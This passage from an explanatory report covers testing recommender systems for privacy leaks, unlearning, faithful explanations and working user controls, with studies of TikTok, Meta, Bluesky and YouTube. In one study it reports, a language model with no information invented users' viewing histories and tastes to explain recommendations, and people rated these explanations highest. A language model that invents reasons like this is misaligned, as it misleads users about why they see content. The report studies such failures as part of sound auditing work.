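Before a release, testers should let the attacker retrain against the new model. If the attacker can then use the same budget to get a target item into the top ten for clearly more users than on the current model, the company should not release the new model, even if it is more accurate.

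### What recommendations reveal

A recommender model can leak information about the data it was trained on. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a particular record was in that data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that target a person, a single interaction or a social tie. Learning that someone's data trained a shopping site's model may reveal only that they shop there, which is much less serious than learning that a health recommender's data included their treatment for HIV. Friends tend to get similar recommendations, which can help an attacker guess who knows whom.

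The simplest attacks need only a list of recommendations and some knowledge of the person's past behaviour. If the list resembles that behaviour more than it resembles what is generally popular, the attacker guesses that the person's data was in the training set. This guess is often unreliable, because someone with the same tastes might get the same list without their data having been in the training set, and lists of ten items or fewer tend to give a weak signal.

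A company should test against a stronger attacker, because it can't know who will get hold of its model's scores. He, Gu and Chen (2025), in *RecPS*, assumed an attacker who sees the predicted probability for each item. Their test works as follows:

1. Train about 500 models, each on a random half of the records.
2. For each record, compare the models that saw it with those that did not. Models are usually more certain about records they have seen.
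3. Guess that a model saw the record if its certainty is above a threshold.
4. Calculate the true positive rate (TPR), which is how often the attack says "seen" when that is right, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is how often it says "seen" when that is wrong.

A record's privacy score is ln(TPR ÷ FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates at the threshold that makes the ratio largest. A person's score is the average of their records' scores.

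He, Gu and Chen ran the test on two types of recommender, each with three datasets covering films, music and beauty products. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack could tell them apart more than 90% of the time in all six cases, and about 99% of the time for music and beauty. People's scores ranged from 4.06 to 4.97, equivalent to ratios of about 58 to 144.

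The individual scores are less certain than they look. A ratio of 144 requires a false positive rate below 0.7%, which is one or two of the roughly 250 models trained without the record. Choosing the best threshold for each record also tends to inflate the ratio. But neither problem affects the finding that the attack could usually distinguish the two kinds of record.

Federated learning, which keeps data on users' devices, doesn't necessarily prevent such leaks. He, Chen and colleagues describe an attack by the central server, which receives model updates from the devices. The server could infer people's interactions from these updates with more than 90% accuracy, although the attack required some of the training settings.

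### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. The guarantee also limits membership attacks, because ln(TPR ÷ FPR) can't be greater than ε. At ε = 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% could recognise at most about 2.7% of the records that were in the data. For records with a ratio of 58, the limit would be 58%.

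If a privacy guarantee covers single records, the ε for a whole person is the sum of the values for their records. With an ε of 1 per record, someone with 50 interactions has an ε of 50, which guarantees almost no protection against others finding out whether their data was used. A company that advertises a value of ε should therefore state whether it applies to a click or to a person.

How much recommendation quality is lost depends heavily on the model. Parsarad and Wagner compared two methods, one that randomly alters people's data before training and one that limits each example's influence during training and adds noise to the updates. With the second method, a neural recommender lost less than 10% of its NDCG at ε of about 1. Two simpler models lost more, especially for niche users, and a fourth had NDCG close to zero for niche users. He, Chen and colleagues cite much worse results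 from other systems. In one, noise made attacks up to 67% less effective but reduced accuracy by 65%. In another, a 40% reduction in attacks came with a 90% loss of performance. These figures are hard to compare, partly because the same ε can give different levels of protection with different methods.

Adding noise only where it is most needed can reduce the loss of accuracy. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a recommender that bases its suggestions on a small set of similar users and reuses the same users as often as possible. As a result, fewer people's data is exposed enough to need noise, and accuracy is higher than when noise is added to everyone's data.

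If a company claims ε = 1 for single records and an attack achieves a ratio clearly above 2.7 after allowing for δ and sampling error, the claim is false and the release should stop. A lower ratio doesn't prove the claim, because a better attack might disprove it.

### Checking that data has really gone

When a company deletes someone's records from its database, the recommender model still contains what it learned from them. The most reliable fix is to retrain the model without the records, but this is slow. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. The team leaders said deletion requests affected the model only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which could take a day. Researchers are therefore developing "unlearning" methods, which adjust the existing model so that it behaves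 as if it had never been trained on the data.

Proving that unlearning worked is difficult. If a membership attack still finds the deleted record, the deletion failed, but an attack that finds nothing may just have been too weak. Comparing the model's internal numbers with those of a retrained model is also inconclusive, because two properly retrained models can differ a lot by chance. Records of the training process aren't enough either. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that a company can forge them by reordering the data.

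Lubitzsch and colleagues instead test something users would notice. Some people ask a shop to forget their purchases of sensitive items, such as alcohol or meat. The testers delete these purchases one person at a time, then count how many of those people still get a sensitive item in their top 20. They do the same with a model retrained without the purchases:

difference = share affected with the retrained model − share affected after unlearning

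For film ratings, the seven unlearning methods tested were within 1.5 percentage points of retraining wherever they applied. For grocery baskets from the delivery service Instacart, one method failed and the other six did 23 to 52 points worse than retraining. The researchers conclude that at least one method matches retraining in most settings, but most methods are still too slow or too ineffective for companies to use.

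Even perfect data deletion doesn't guarantee that sensitive items disappear from a user's recommendations. A retrained model may still recommend beer to someone because people with similar shopping baskets buy it. Users who never want to see alcohol again also need a filter.

The same methods can remove fake interactions after an attack. Lubitzsch and colleagues added spam equal to 1% of the training data, then tried to unlearn it. The most consistent method brought NDCG to within about 5% of a retrained model's on all four datasets, but another left one shopping recommender with almost no accuracy.

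Researchers disagree about how much data a test should delete. Lubitzsch and colleagues consider the 5% used in earlier tests unrealistically high, because real requests arrive a few at a time, and their sensitive-item test deletes only 0.01% of interactions. *Obliviate* (2026) argues that 1–5% is too little to test a method properly. It adds fake interactions for 20% of users and then deletes them, so that no real information about tastes is lost. Both tests are useful, since a method could handle one large deletion well and still get worse over thousands of small ones.

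A company should not use an unlearning method if the resulting model still recommends the sensitive items to noticeably more people than a retrained model would. On the Instacart data, every method would fail this test, and the company would have to retrain.

Deletion can also make recommendations worse for everyone else. When He, Gu and Chen removed the 5% of users with the highest privacy scores from the music data, the share of relevant items in the top 100 fell by 11% for one model and 37% for the other. Removing only the riskiest 70% of those users' interactions brought all of their scores below the original cut-off and reduced the losses to 10% and 16%. Removing the users entirely also raised the privacy scores of 10–20% of those who remained, by at most about 0.015, because a record can stand out more once similar ones have gone.

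## Measuring users' trust and testing whether explanations are true

A recommender can pass tests of accuracy, fairness and privacy while its users trust it too much or too little. Explanations such as "because you watched *Interstellar*" can change how much people trust it, whether or not the explanations are true. Researchers therefore have to measure trust and check the truth of explanations separately.

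### Asking people and watching what they do

Researchers usually measure perceived trust with a questionnaire. In ResQue, which Pu, Chen and Hu published in 2011, users say how far they agree with statements about a recommender. The statements cover the qualities users see in the system, their beliefs about it, their attitudes towards it and what they intend to do, such as use it again. Trust is one of the attitudes, measured with statements such as "The recommender can be trusted." Uğurel and Yabe note that the questionnaire measures things that clicks can't, such as how confident people are in their decisions.

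Like O'Neill's question "Do you trust teachers?", that statement doesn't say what the trust is for. A statement that names a task, such as "I would let this app choose a film for me tonight", is easier to answer and to compare with the app's record.

A trust score also doesn't show why trust rose or fell. *Explaining the User Experience of Recommender Systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) proposes a framework that links what engineers change to what users notice, then to how users feel about the system and behave. Suppose a streaming service adds a slider for more varied films, and trust rises. If people with the slider also report more control, and this statistically accounts for the rise in trust, the slider probably worked by making them feel in control. If they report no more control than before, the rise probably has another cause, such as a new page design. The framework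 also includes personal traits and circumstances, since some people trust any system more readily than others. But it measures only how much control users think they have, so a slider that merely seemed to work could produce the same results.

Researchers can also measure trust through behaviour, by counting how often users follow a recommendation, how often they first check it by reading reviews or looking at alternatives, and how often they drop their own choice in favour of the system's. Changed choices are the most informative, because someone who already wanted to see a film would accept a recommendation for it even without trusting the system. Factors other than trust affect all these measures. For example, people in a hurry check less, and many take whatever is at the top of the list.

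### Whether reliance follows quality

To find out whether trust is well placed, researchers can vary the true quality of the recommendations and see whether people rely more on the good ones. They might recruit people whose tastes they know from past ratings and offer each person ten films, five that the person would probably enjoy and five that they probably wouldn't, all presented in the same way. Here are some invented results for two styles of explanation:

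| | Good films accepted | Poor films accepted | All films accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points |
| Style A | 80% | 65% | 72.5% | 15 points |
| Style B | 70% | 20% | 45% | 50 points |

Style A persuades people to accept far more films but makes them worse at telling good recommendations from poor ones. Style B helps them choose, yet a company that looked only at total acceptances would conclude that it had no effect. This test also doesn't require researchers to put trust and trustworthiness on the same scale, but they must deliberately give people some bad recommendations, which is easier to justify for films than for loans.

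In a related experiment, reported in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) varied what the explanations were based on. Their film recommender follows links in a database, for example from *Interstellar*, which a user has watched, to the category "drama film" and then to *Dark Water*, which it recommends. This path is the true reason for the recommendation. The researchers asked a language model to explain such recommendations, but gave it the path in only some cases. 216 people then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation."

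| What the language model received besides the film's title | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The path | 3.12 |
| Films the user had watched | 3.49 |
| Films watched, and a note that the user was not an expert | 3.49 |
| Films watched, the same note, and an instruction to aim for transparency | 3.57 |
| Only the note and the instruction | 3.63 |

In the last row, the model had no information about the user's tastes or why the system had chosen the film. It made up a viewing history or a favourite genre, and people rated these explanations highest. Of the six statements, participants agreed most with "The explanation would help me to identify when the recommendations are wrong" (average 3.78), even though the model had written four of the five kinds of explanation without information about the real reason.

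The comparison somewhat disadvantages the true explanations, which averaged only one sentence, because people tended to rate longer explanations higher. Participants were also judging films recommended to somebody else, and Wardatzky and colleagues accept that people might spot an invented preference more easily if it were attributed to them. None of the six statements was directly about trust. Still, the results show that a company can't use ratings like these to check whether explanations are true. Replacing the people with language models doesn't help, since the 14 models that rated the same explanations also gave the true ones the lowest ratings.

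### Seven aims that can conflict

Tintarev and Masthoff, whose list of aims is widely used in this field, distinguish seven things that an explanation can be for. Each needs its own test:

| Aim | What the explanation should do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | Can users predict what it will recommend next? |
| Scrutability | Help users correct the system | Can they find and fix a wrong assumption about them? |
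| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | Do they report more trust or follow more advice? |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Do they still like what they chose after trying it? |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to accept an item | Do more people accept it? |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | How long do they take? |
| Satisfaction | Make the system pleasant to use | Do they say they like it? |

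Persuasion conflicts most obviously with good decisions. An explanation that praises a camera's lens but omits its poor battery will sell more cameras and disappoint more buyers. Satisfaction can conflict with speed, because participants in Wardatzky and colleagues' study preferred longer explanations that were harder to read. Explanations can also conflict with other people's privacy. Ge and colleagues give the example of telling users that a product appears because their friends clicked on it, which reveals those clicks.

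Bilgic and Mooney devised a way to separate persuasion from good decisions in 2005, using a book recommender. Participants first rated a book after seeing only the explanation for it. They then rated it again after trying it, which in this experiment meant reading about it on its Amazon page, since reading whole books would have taken too long. The measure is:

gap = rating after the explanation − rating after trying the item

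A positive gap means the explanation oversold the book. Explanations that showed how similar readers had rated a book led people to expect too much. On average, people's expectations were closer to their later ratings when the explanation listed keywords from the book or showed which of their own past ratings had influenced the recommendation.

The average gap between expected and actual ratings can be small even when the errors are large. If someone expects to rate two books 5 and 1 but then gives both a 3, the average gap is zero, although each expectation was wrong by two points. Testers should also report the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign. They also need to assign items to people, because in ordinary use people don't try items after an explanation has put them off.

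Tintarev and Masthoff applied the same idea to films and cameras in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2012). Tailoring explanations to each person's interests made people judge items less accurately, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It could also make people more satisfied with the explanations, so a company that tested only satisfaction might have chosen the less useful version.

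An explanation can pass Bilgic and Mooney's test and still be false. The explanation "You like clever thrillers" might accurately predict that someone will enjoy a film, even if the system recommended it only because it was popular. It would then mislead a user who wanted to know how the system works or how to change what it recommends.

### Removing the stated reason

An explanation is plausible if it sounds like a good reason for the recommendation, and faithful if it gives the reason that led the system to make that recommendation. Testing for plausibility and testing for faithfulness require different evidence. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) separates user-oriented evaluation, which compares an explanation with what the user praised in a review, from model-oriented evaluation, which concerns the model's behaviour.

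The most direct test of faithfulness is to remove the stated reason and see whether the recommendation changes. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, did this for explanations of the form "We recommend this movie to you because you watched the following movies." They deleted those films from the user's history, retrained the model and calculated:

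counterfactual score = highest score of any other film − score of the recommended film

Both scores come from the retrained model. Suppose the service recommended *Dark Water* because of three films the user had watched. If *Dark Water* scores 0.70 after retraining and its best rival scores 0.78, the result is 0.08 and *Dark Water* has lost first place, which supports the explanation. If *Dark Water* scores 0.85 and the rival scores 0.78, the result is −0.07, and the service would have recommended *Dark Water* anyway.

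This score can be misleading because the system treats the three deleted films as unseen and can recommend them. One of them might take first place because it suits the user's tastes, even if deleting it did not change the score of *Dark Water*. Testers can avoid this by leaving the deleted films out of the new ranking. They should also delete three other films at random from the same history for comparison, because almost any deletion can shift a close ranking. Deleting the films given as reasons should have a clearly larger effect than deleting the random ones.

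A negative result can also mislead. If someone has watched thirty science fiction films, deleting any three may change nothing, although all thirty contributed. "Because you watch a lot of science fiction" would then be a better explanation than a list of three titles, and testers could check it by deleting all thirty. The film recommender described earlier had a similar problem, since several retrieval methods hid one another's effects.

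Retraining a large model for every explanation takes a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues got similar results by updating only the numbers representing the user. Newer methods leave the model unchanged and hide parts of the user's history from it. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) gives an example in which hiding the films listed as reasons made *The Lion King* fall sharply in the ranking. Hiding history shows what the current model relies on, whereas retraining shows what would have happened if the user had never watched those films. Hiding history is probably the better test for answering "Why am I seeing this now?" and takes less computation.

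Testers can also use cases where they already know the answer. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) uses four cases in which the recommendation should clearly be based on certain places the user visited, then checks whether the explanation names those places. This is useful for catching gross errors, but four obvious cases are weak evidence about difficult ones.

People don't necessarily prefer faithful explanations. Yao and colleagues surveyed 400 people, used 384 of the responses, and compared the average ratings of explanations with the counterfactual score and with simpler measures, such as how far the films' genres overlapped. The counterfactual score had the highest correlation with ratings on most questions, including trust (0.37, against 0.33 for genre overlap). But genre overlap had a higher correlation with ratings of whether an explanation helped people understand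 how the system works (0.46, against 0.37). One participant wrote, "The genres are matched. I can understand it." People seem to have rated an explanation as transparent when it matched their own idea of how a recommender works.

Even these results are uncertain, because the survey contained only twelve explanations and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The explanation with the highest counterfactual score got 4.29 out of 5 for trust and the one with the lowest got 3.66, but this compares only two explanations, however many people rated them.

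### TikTok's "You commented on similar videos"

Outsiders can't retrain a platform's model, but they can sometimes prove that an explanation is false without it. In December 2022, TikTok began to explain why it recommended the videos in its "For You" feed. Users could tap a question mark to see the reasons, Dazed reported. TikTok said this was part of its aim to "bring meaningful transparency" to the platform, according to Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the 'why' behind 'For You'*. Social Media Today reported that the listed reasons included "comments you post".

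Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used sock-puppet accounts to test whether TikTok's explanations for recommended videos were accurate and complete. Scripts ran the accounts, so the researchers knew exactly what each one had done. They collected a large set of recommended videos, along with any explanations TikTok gave, and compared the explanations with the accounts' behaviour and with data about the videos.

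TikTok told one account "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of all the videos it recommended, though the account had never posted a comment. Many other explanations conflicted with what the accounts had done. Some reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country," were always included but had nothing to do with the individual user.

This is strong evidence against the explanations because it doesn't depend on any theory of how TikTok ranks videos. An account with no comments can't have commented on similar videos. The 34% is a minimum for that account, since the test catches only reasons that contradict the account's history. If an account had liked one cooking video, "You liked similar videos" would pass, even if that like had no effect on the ranking.

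The audit can't show why the false reasons appeared. The text might have come from a rule with a bug or a model that guessed a likely reason, or "you" might have meant a group of similar users. The audit also can't show how often real users see false reasons. Most real users have commented at some point, so for them the same sentence could be true, or at least harder to disprove. The 34% figure describes one account, although *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to several.

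TikTok does not appear to have replied publicly to the finding, and it may have fixed the fault since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and often held only for a short time. Solarova and colleagues cite the 34% figure, and *Towards transparent recommender systems* (Wengeler, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues, 2025) mentions the account that had never commented, but neither group repeated the test. Solarova and colleagues also warn that it is circular for auditors to judge a platform by explanations the platform itself produced.

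TikTok could prevent this error with one line of code that withholds the explanation from anyone who has never commented. The explanation could then be true, but it would not necessarily be faithful, because the user's comments might still have played no part in the recommendation.

### Explanations that language models write

Older systems explained recommendations by filling in fixed sentences such as "You commented on similar videos." A language model can write a different explanation for every user and item, so it can also make more kinds of mistakes. According to *From latent factors to language* (2025), most methods that use language models add the explanation afterwards to a recommender whose workings are hidden. The explanation is then either a guess or based on whatever information the engineers provide.

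In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) tested six explanation generators on Amazon products. They used a language model to split each customer's review into single claims, then measured the share of claims in the generated explanation that the review supported. For example, if a review describes a sweater with a cute design, cheap material and a true-to-size fit, an explanation that mentions a cute design, soft wool and a warm lining would have one supported claim out of three, a precision of 33%.

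That is about the best average any of the generators achieved. Their precision ranged from 4% to 33% across the five product categories. The same generators scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of how similar their explanations were in meaning to the reference texts. An explanation can score well on similarity by sounding like something a customer would write about a sweater, even if its claims about this sweater have no support.

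These precision figures probably overstate the problem. A sweater can have a warm lining that the reviewer didn't mention, so an unsupported claim isn't always false. The generators were also old by 2026 standards, and the one with the best figure used Llama 2, a language model from 2023. More importantly, the test compares explanations with customers' opinions, although an explanation should identify what influenced the recommendation. *FIRE* (2025) objects to treating reviews as model explanations because reviews describe what someone felt after buying a product.

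An explanation can get every fact right and still give the wrong reason. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes explanations that mention an item's real features, but ones the user doesn't care about. A hotel may have a gym, but "because it has a gym" is a poor explanation for someone who has never used one and chose every previous hotel for its quiet rooms. Checking the hotel's details would not reveal this mistake.

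The most promising evidence comes from giving the language model the true reason to express. In the 180 explanations that Wardatzky and colleagues inspected, the model used the recommender's path whenever the prompt included it. When the prompt also listed films the user had watched, the model ignored the list, but this did not make the explanations less faithful. A language model can therefore probably report a real reason if the recommender supplies one. However, the researchers checked only that the information appeared, and a model could still add an invented detail to a true path.

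Some newer systems use a language model to make recommendations and show its written reasoning as the explanation. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe this as a way to make such recommenders easier to explain. The reasoning still needs the counterfactual test, because a model can write a sensible argument for a choice that depended on something else. If it writes that it chose a film for the director, testers can change the director's name in the prompt and see whether the film's rank changes.

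### Accepting or rejecting an explanation feature

A company could put a new explanation feature through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Write down what each explanation claims and what it is for. "You commented on similar videos" claims that the user commented, that the videos were similar and, since it answers the question "why this video?", that the comments affected the choice.
2. Compare the factual claims with the user's records and the item's details. Reject the feature if more than one explanation in 1,000 is false. As with the betting claim, supporting that limit takes about 3,000 explanations with no errors.
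3. Remove the stated reason and, for comparison, an equal amount of random history. Reject the feature if the stated reasons don't lower the item's rank clearly more than the random ones do.
4. Have people rate items after reading the explanation and again after trying them. Reject the feature if it makes their expectations less accurate than no explanation would.
5. Mix good and poor recommendations. Reject the feature if it makes people worse at telling them apart, even if they accept more recommendations overall.
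6. Repeat the tests for different groups of users, since Ge and colleagues warn that the quality of explanations can vary between groups, and again whenever the ranking model changes.

People's ratings are useful for choosing between versions that pass. A feature that fails only the third step may still be worth keeping if the company rewords it. "You have watched other gardening videos" can be a helpful and true reminder if the app doesn't present it as the reason for the recommendation.

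## Building user controls and testing whether they work

An explanation such as "because you watch a lot of football" is most useful to people who can act on it. Someone who watched football for a month during a tournament may want the system to drop that interest, and needs a control for removing it.

How well a control works depends largely on what the system does with the instruction. Suppose a user asks for fewer posts like post A, the angry political post. The system could treat the request as a rule and remove such posts, lower their scores, or just add the request to the user's history as more evidence for the model. Lowering the scores may not change the ranking. With Twitter's revised 2023 weights, halving post A's score would bring it to 0.69, still well above the 0.37 of post B, the explainer. An instruction is binding if the system has to follow it whatever the user does afterwards,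 and only a signal if it does not.

| Control | What the system does with the instruction | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on one item ("Not interested") | Lowers the scores of similar items, or learns from the tap | Usually not |
| Topic exclusion | Filters out items that match a word, or shows a topic less often | Word filters are, for items they recognise; topic sliders usually aren't |
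| Written request ("fewer disaster videos") | Interprets the text and combines it with other signals | Usually not |
| Reset | Discards what it has inferred and starts learning again | Only for past behaviour |
| Choice of feed | Replaces one ranking with another | Yes, while the user stays on that feed |
| Direct setting of weights | Puts the user's numbers into the scoring formula | Yes, but the system still makes the predictions |

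### Controls on Meta's apps and TikTok

Most of Meta's controls work as signals to the recommender. According to Meta's *User Control*, the recommender takes it into account when someone taps "Not interested" on a recommended post. Facebook introduced this button in 2022 as "Show less". Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quotes the company as saying that a tap would "temporarily" lower a post's ranking score. Meta (2022) also trained a model on these taps to predict what people wanted, but the recommender already used thousands of other signals, and the taps were far rarer than likes.

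Some of Meta's other controls are closer to rules. Users can hide suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain chosen words, so a vegetarian could block "steak". A video of a steak with no caption might still appear. Users can also stop all suggested posts in their feed for 30 days.

"Your Algorithm" shows people the topics that Meta's system infers they are interested in and lets them add or remove some. Instagram launched it for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). Social Media Today reported that users can tap a topic to see example videos. These examples help them check what the label covers.

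On 13 October 2026, Facebook added written requests to its algorithm controls. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can type what they want to see more or less of, and that the main feed and Reels respond immediately. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested".

A user control may change recommendations only temporarily. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period. Someone who adds gardening would presumably see more of it at first, but later the amount would depend mostly on whether they watched it. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta also combines written instructions with its existing signals. A request to see less of something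 may therefore be weighed against the user's viewing history.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, has two versions of the written request. With "Dear Algo", launched in February 2026, a user publishes a post such as "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts." Asking for fewer gambling posts this way could publicly reveal a gambling problem. "Your Algo", which followed in June, keeps the request private and lets users choose whether it lasts one, three or seven days. A stated duration is clearer than "temporarily", but someone who wanted to avoid gambling posts for a year would have to repeat the request every week.

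TikTok's "Manage Topics" has sliders for broad subjects such as sports, travel and food. Trattner notes that, according to TikTok, the sliders do not remove a subject completely. TikTok's keyword filters are more precise, and since 2025 they have also covered related words, so blocking "remodeling" blocks "renovation" too.

Instagram also offers a reset, which clears a user's personalisation and then rebuilds it from what they do next. This suits someone who wants a fresh start, but is less useful for someone who wants to remove one interest permanently, because they lose all the others and the unwanted one can come back.

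Teenagers have a similarly mixed set of options. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, compared YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with teenagers. The school's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* reports that Moy identified nine common types of control, which vary widely between platforms. Moy also concluded that the controls are quite limited, and that little is known about how platforms label content or how the controls change what users see. A list of controls is therefore weak evidence of how much control a teenager has.

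### Choosing a feed or setting its weights

People who switch to another feed know their choice will be applied in full, although the platform still designs all the feeds they can choose from. Meta lets users choose a reverse-chronological feed, or one limited to friends or favourite accounts, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer an option without profiling.

Bluesky, a social network built on an open technical standard, lets anyone design a feed and offer it to other users. Willison (2026) describes one called "For You", which about 72,000 people use. Its developer runs it from a gaming PC in their living room. The feed finds people who like the same posts as the user and recommends other posts those people like.

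MySky, another Bluesky feed, lets users change the ranking itself. DiResta and Kramer present it in an article written largely by two of its creators, Renée DiResta and Jonathan Stray, who report more than 60,000 daily users. Its settings follow the stages of an ordinary recommender:

- **Sources:** Users decide how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. Users can also limit the feed to the last few hours or extend it to a week.
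- **Ranking:** Sliders set how much weight to give to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post is. Another slider controls politics.
- **Variety:** Two penalties reduce repeated authors and repeated topics.

Suppose MySky scores post A 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and post B 0.4 and 0.8. It multiplies each score by its slider setting and adds the results. With both sliders at 0.5, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.60, so B ranks first. If the user moves engagement to 0.8 and constructiveness to 0.2, A gets 0.76 and B gets 0.48, so A ranks first. The user decides how much each quality counts, but still depends on MySky's model to identify constructive posts.

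The main argument for third-party feeds is that people can leave a ranking they don't like without leaving the network. A writer for The Markup described repeatedly pressing "Don't recommend channel" on their son's YouTube page as "hand-to-hand combat with the algorithm", and wanted a menu of recommenders instead, including some run by channels they trusted. A supplier that doesn't sell advertising also has less reason to maximise viewing time. The gaming PC example shows that a small supplier can afford to run a feed.

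One objection is that most people won't bother to compare suppliers or adjust sliders. Language models may reduce that effort, though people still have to want a different feed enough to ask for one. With Bluesky's Attie, people can build a feed by typing what they want, according to *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. A writer for Techdirt used AI to build a feed for catching up after a day offline, and had it explain why each story might be useful.

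Privacy is a harder problem. "For You" needs data on what many people have liked, including some who have never used it. Likes on Bluesky are public, but the records that video apps rely on, such as how long someone watched each video, are not. A video platform that opened its ranking to outside suppliers would have to share some of those records with them or run their code on its own computers.

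Few people use these feeds so far, and those who do may be unusual because they had already joined a smaller network that advertises choice of feed. The number of users is therefore weak evidence of what most people on Facebook or TikTok would do.

### What YouTube's buttons did in 2022

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran what was probably the largest experiment on such controls. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer one of these buttons, so differences between the groups were unlikely to arise because different kinds of people prefer different buttons.

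They then checked whether YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones. Their measure was the bad recommendation rate:

bad recommendation rate = pairs in which the new video is too similar to the rejected one ÷ all pairs

Researchers rated about 40,000 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model could rate others, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*. If someone rejected an anti-vaccine video, a cat video would be a good recommendation and another anti-vaccine video a bad one.

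*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the same buttons in August 2022 with 140 sock-puppet accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the political left or the political right. It then either repeated one method of removing that subject 40 times or just refreshed the homepage. The table shows Mozilla's results, as reported by Engadget, and the average change in the subject's share of homepage recommendations in the sock-puppet test.

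| | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Change in the subject's share (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| Dislike (a video already watched) | 12% | −45% |
| Not interested | 11% | −88% |
| No button | – | +32% |

"Not interested" did worst in Mozilla's study and best in the sock-puppet test, perhaps because the methods differed. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as usual and may have watched more videos like the ones they rejected. The scripted accounts consistently rejected videos on one subject and watched nothing else. "Not interested" may work well for someone who uses it persistently and poorly for someone who presses it once. The sock-puppet figures are rough, since each result for a single subject comes from five accounts with ten recommendations each.

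Liu and colleagues also found that after an account used "Don't recommend channel", at most 2% of its homepage recommendations came from the channels it had blocked, but 16–24% were videos on the same subject from other channels. The button worked as labeled, but many users probably wanted it to do more. None of the methods significantly reduced recommendations on the subject in the list that YouTube shows beside a video.

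### When an unwanted topic returns on TikTok

More recently, in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tracked TikTok accounts after the accounts stopped asking for fewer videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. To create accounts with identical histories, they recorded the messages that one account's app sent to TikTok about the videos it watched, altered them to look as if they came from new accounts, and sent them again. TikTok then recommended about as many cooking videos to these clones as to the original account.

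The original accounts watched 25 videos on a topic from the search results, then went through 200 videos in the "For You" feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. By then, the topic made up 38–45% of the feed. For an account that skipped everything, cooking videos made up 8.5% of the feed, and each of the other topics made up 1.5%.

In a first test with cooking, clones that kept watching the topic saw it in 30.5% of the next 400 videos across two accounts. Clones that skipped cooking videos saw it in 16%, and clones that marked them "Not Interested" saw it in 4.75%, which was not significantly different from accounts with no interest in cooking. The "Not Interested" clones watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed the signal from watching. The remaining 4.75% would be a poor result if TikTok promised that the button removes a topic, but it doesn't.

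The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. After another 200 videos, some clones started watching the topic again while others continued to reject it. The table shows how many runs had a "relapse", meaning the clones that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than those that did not.

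| | After skipping | After "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

This shows that later viewing can override an earlier "Not Interested". It doesn't show that the instruction stops working with time alone, because the clones' own viewing brought the topic back. An override may be welcome to someone who has started cooking again, but not to someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches a betting video in a weak moment. The scripts also stuck to one topic more persistently than most people would, and Kaplan and colleagues stress that users who found the button useless may be right about their own feeds.

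### A test for scope, strength, persistence and side effects

A company can test a control by randomly dividing similar accounts into a group that uses it and a group that doesn't. Before the test, it should write down what the control is supposed to do.

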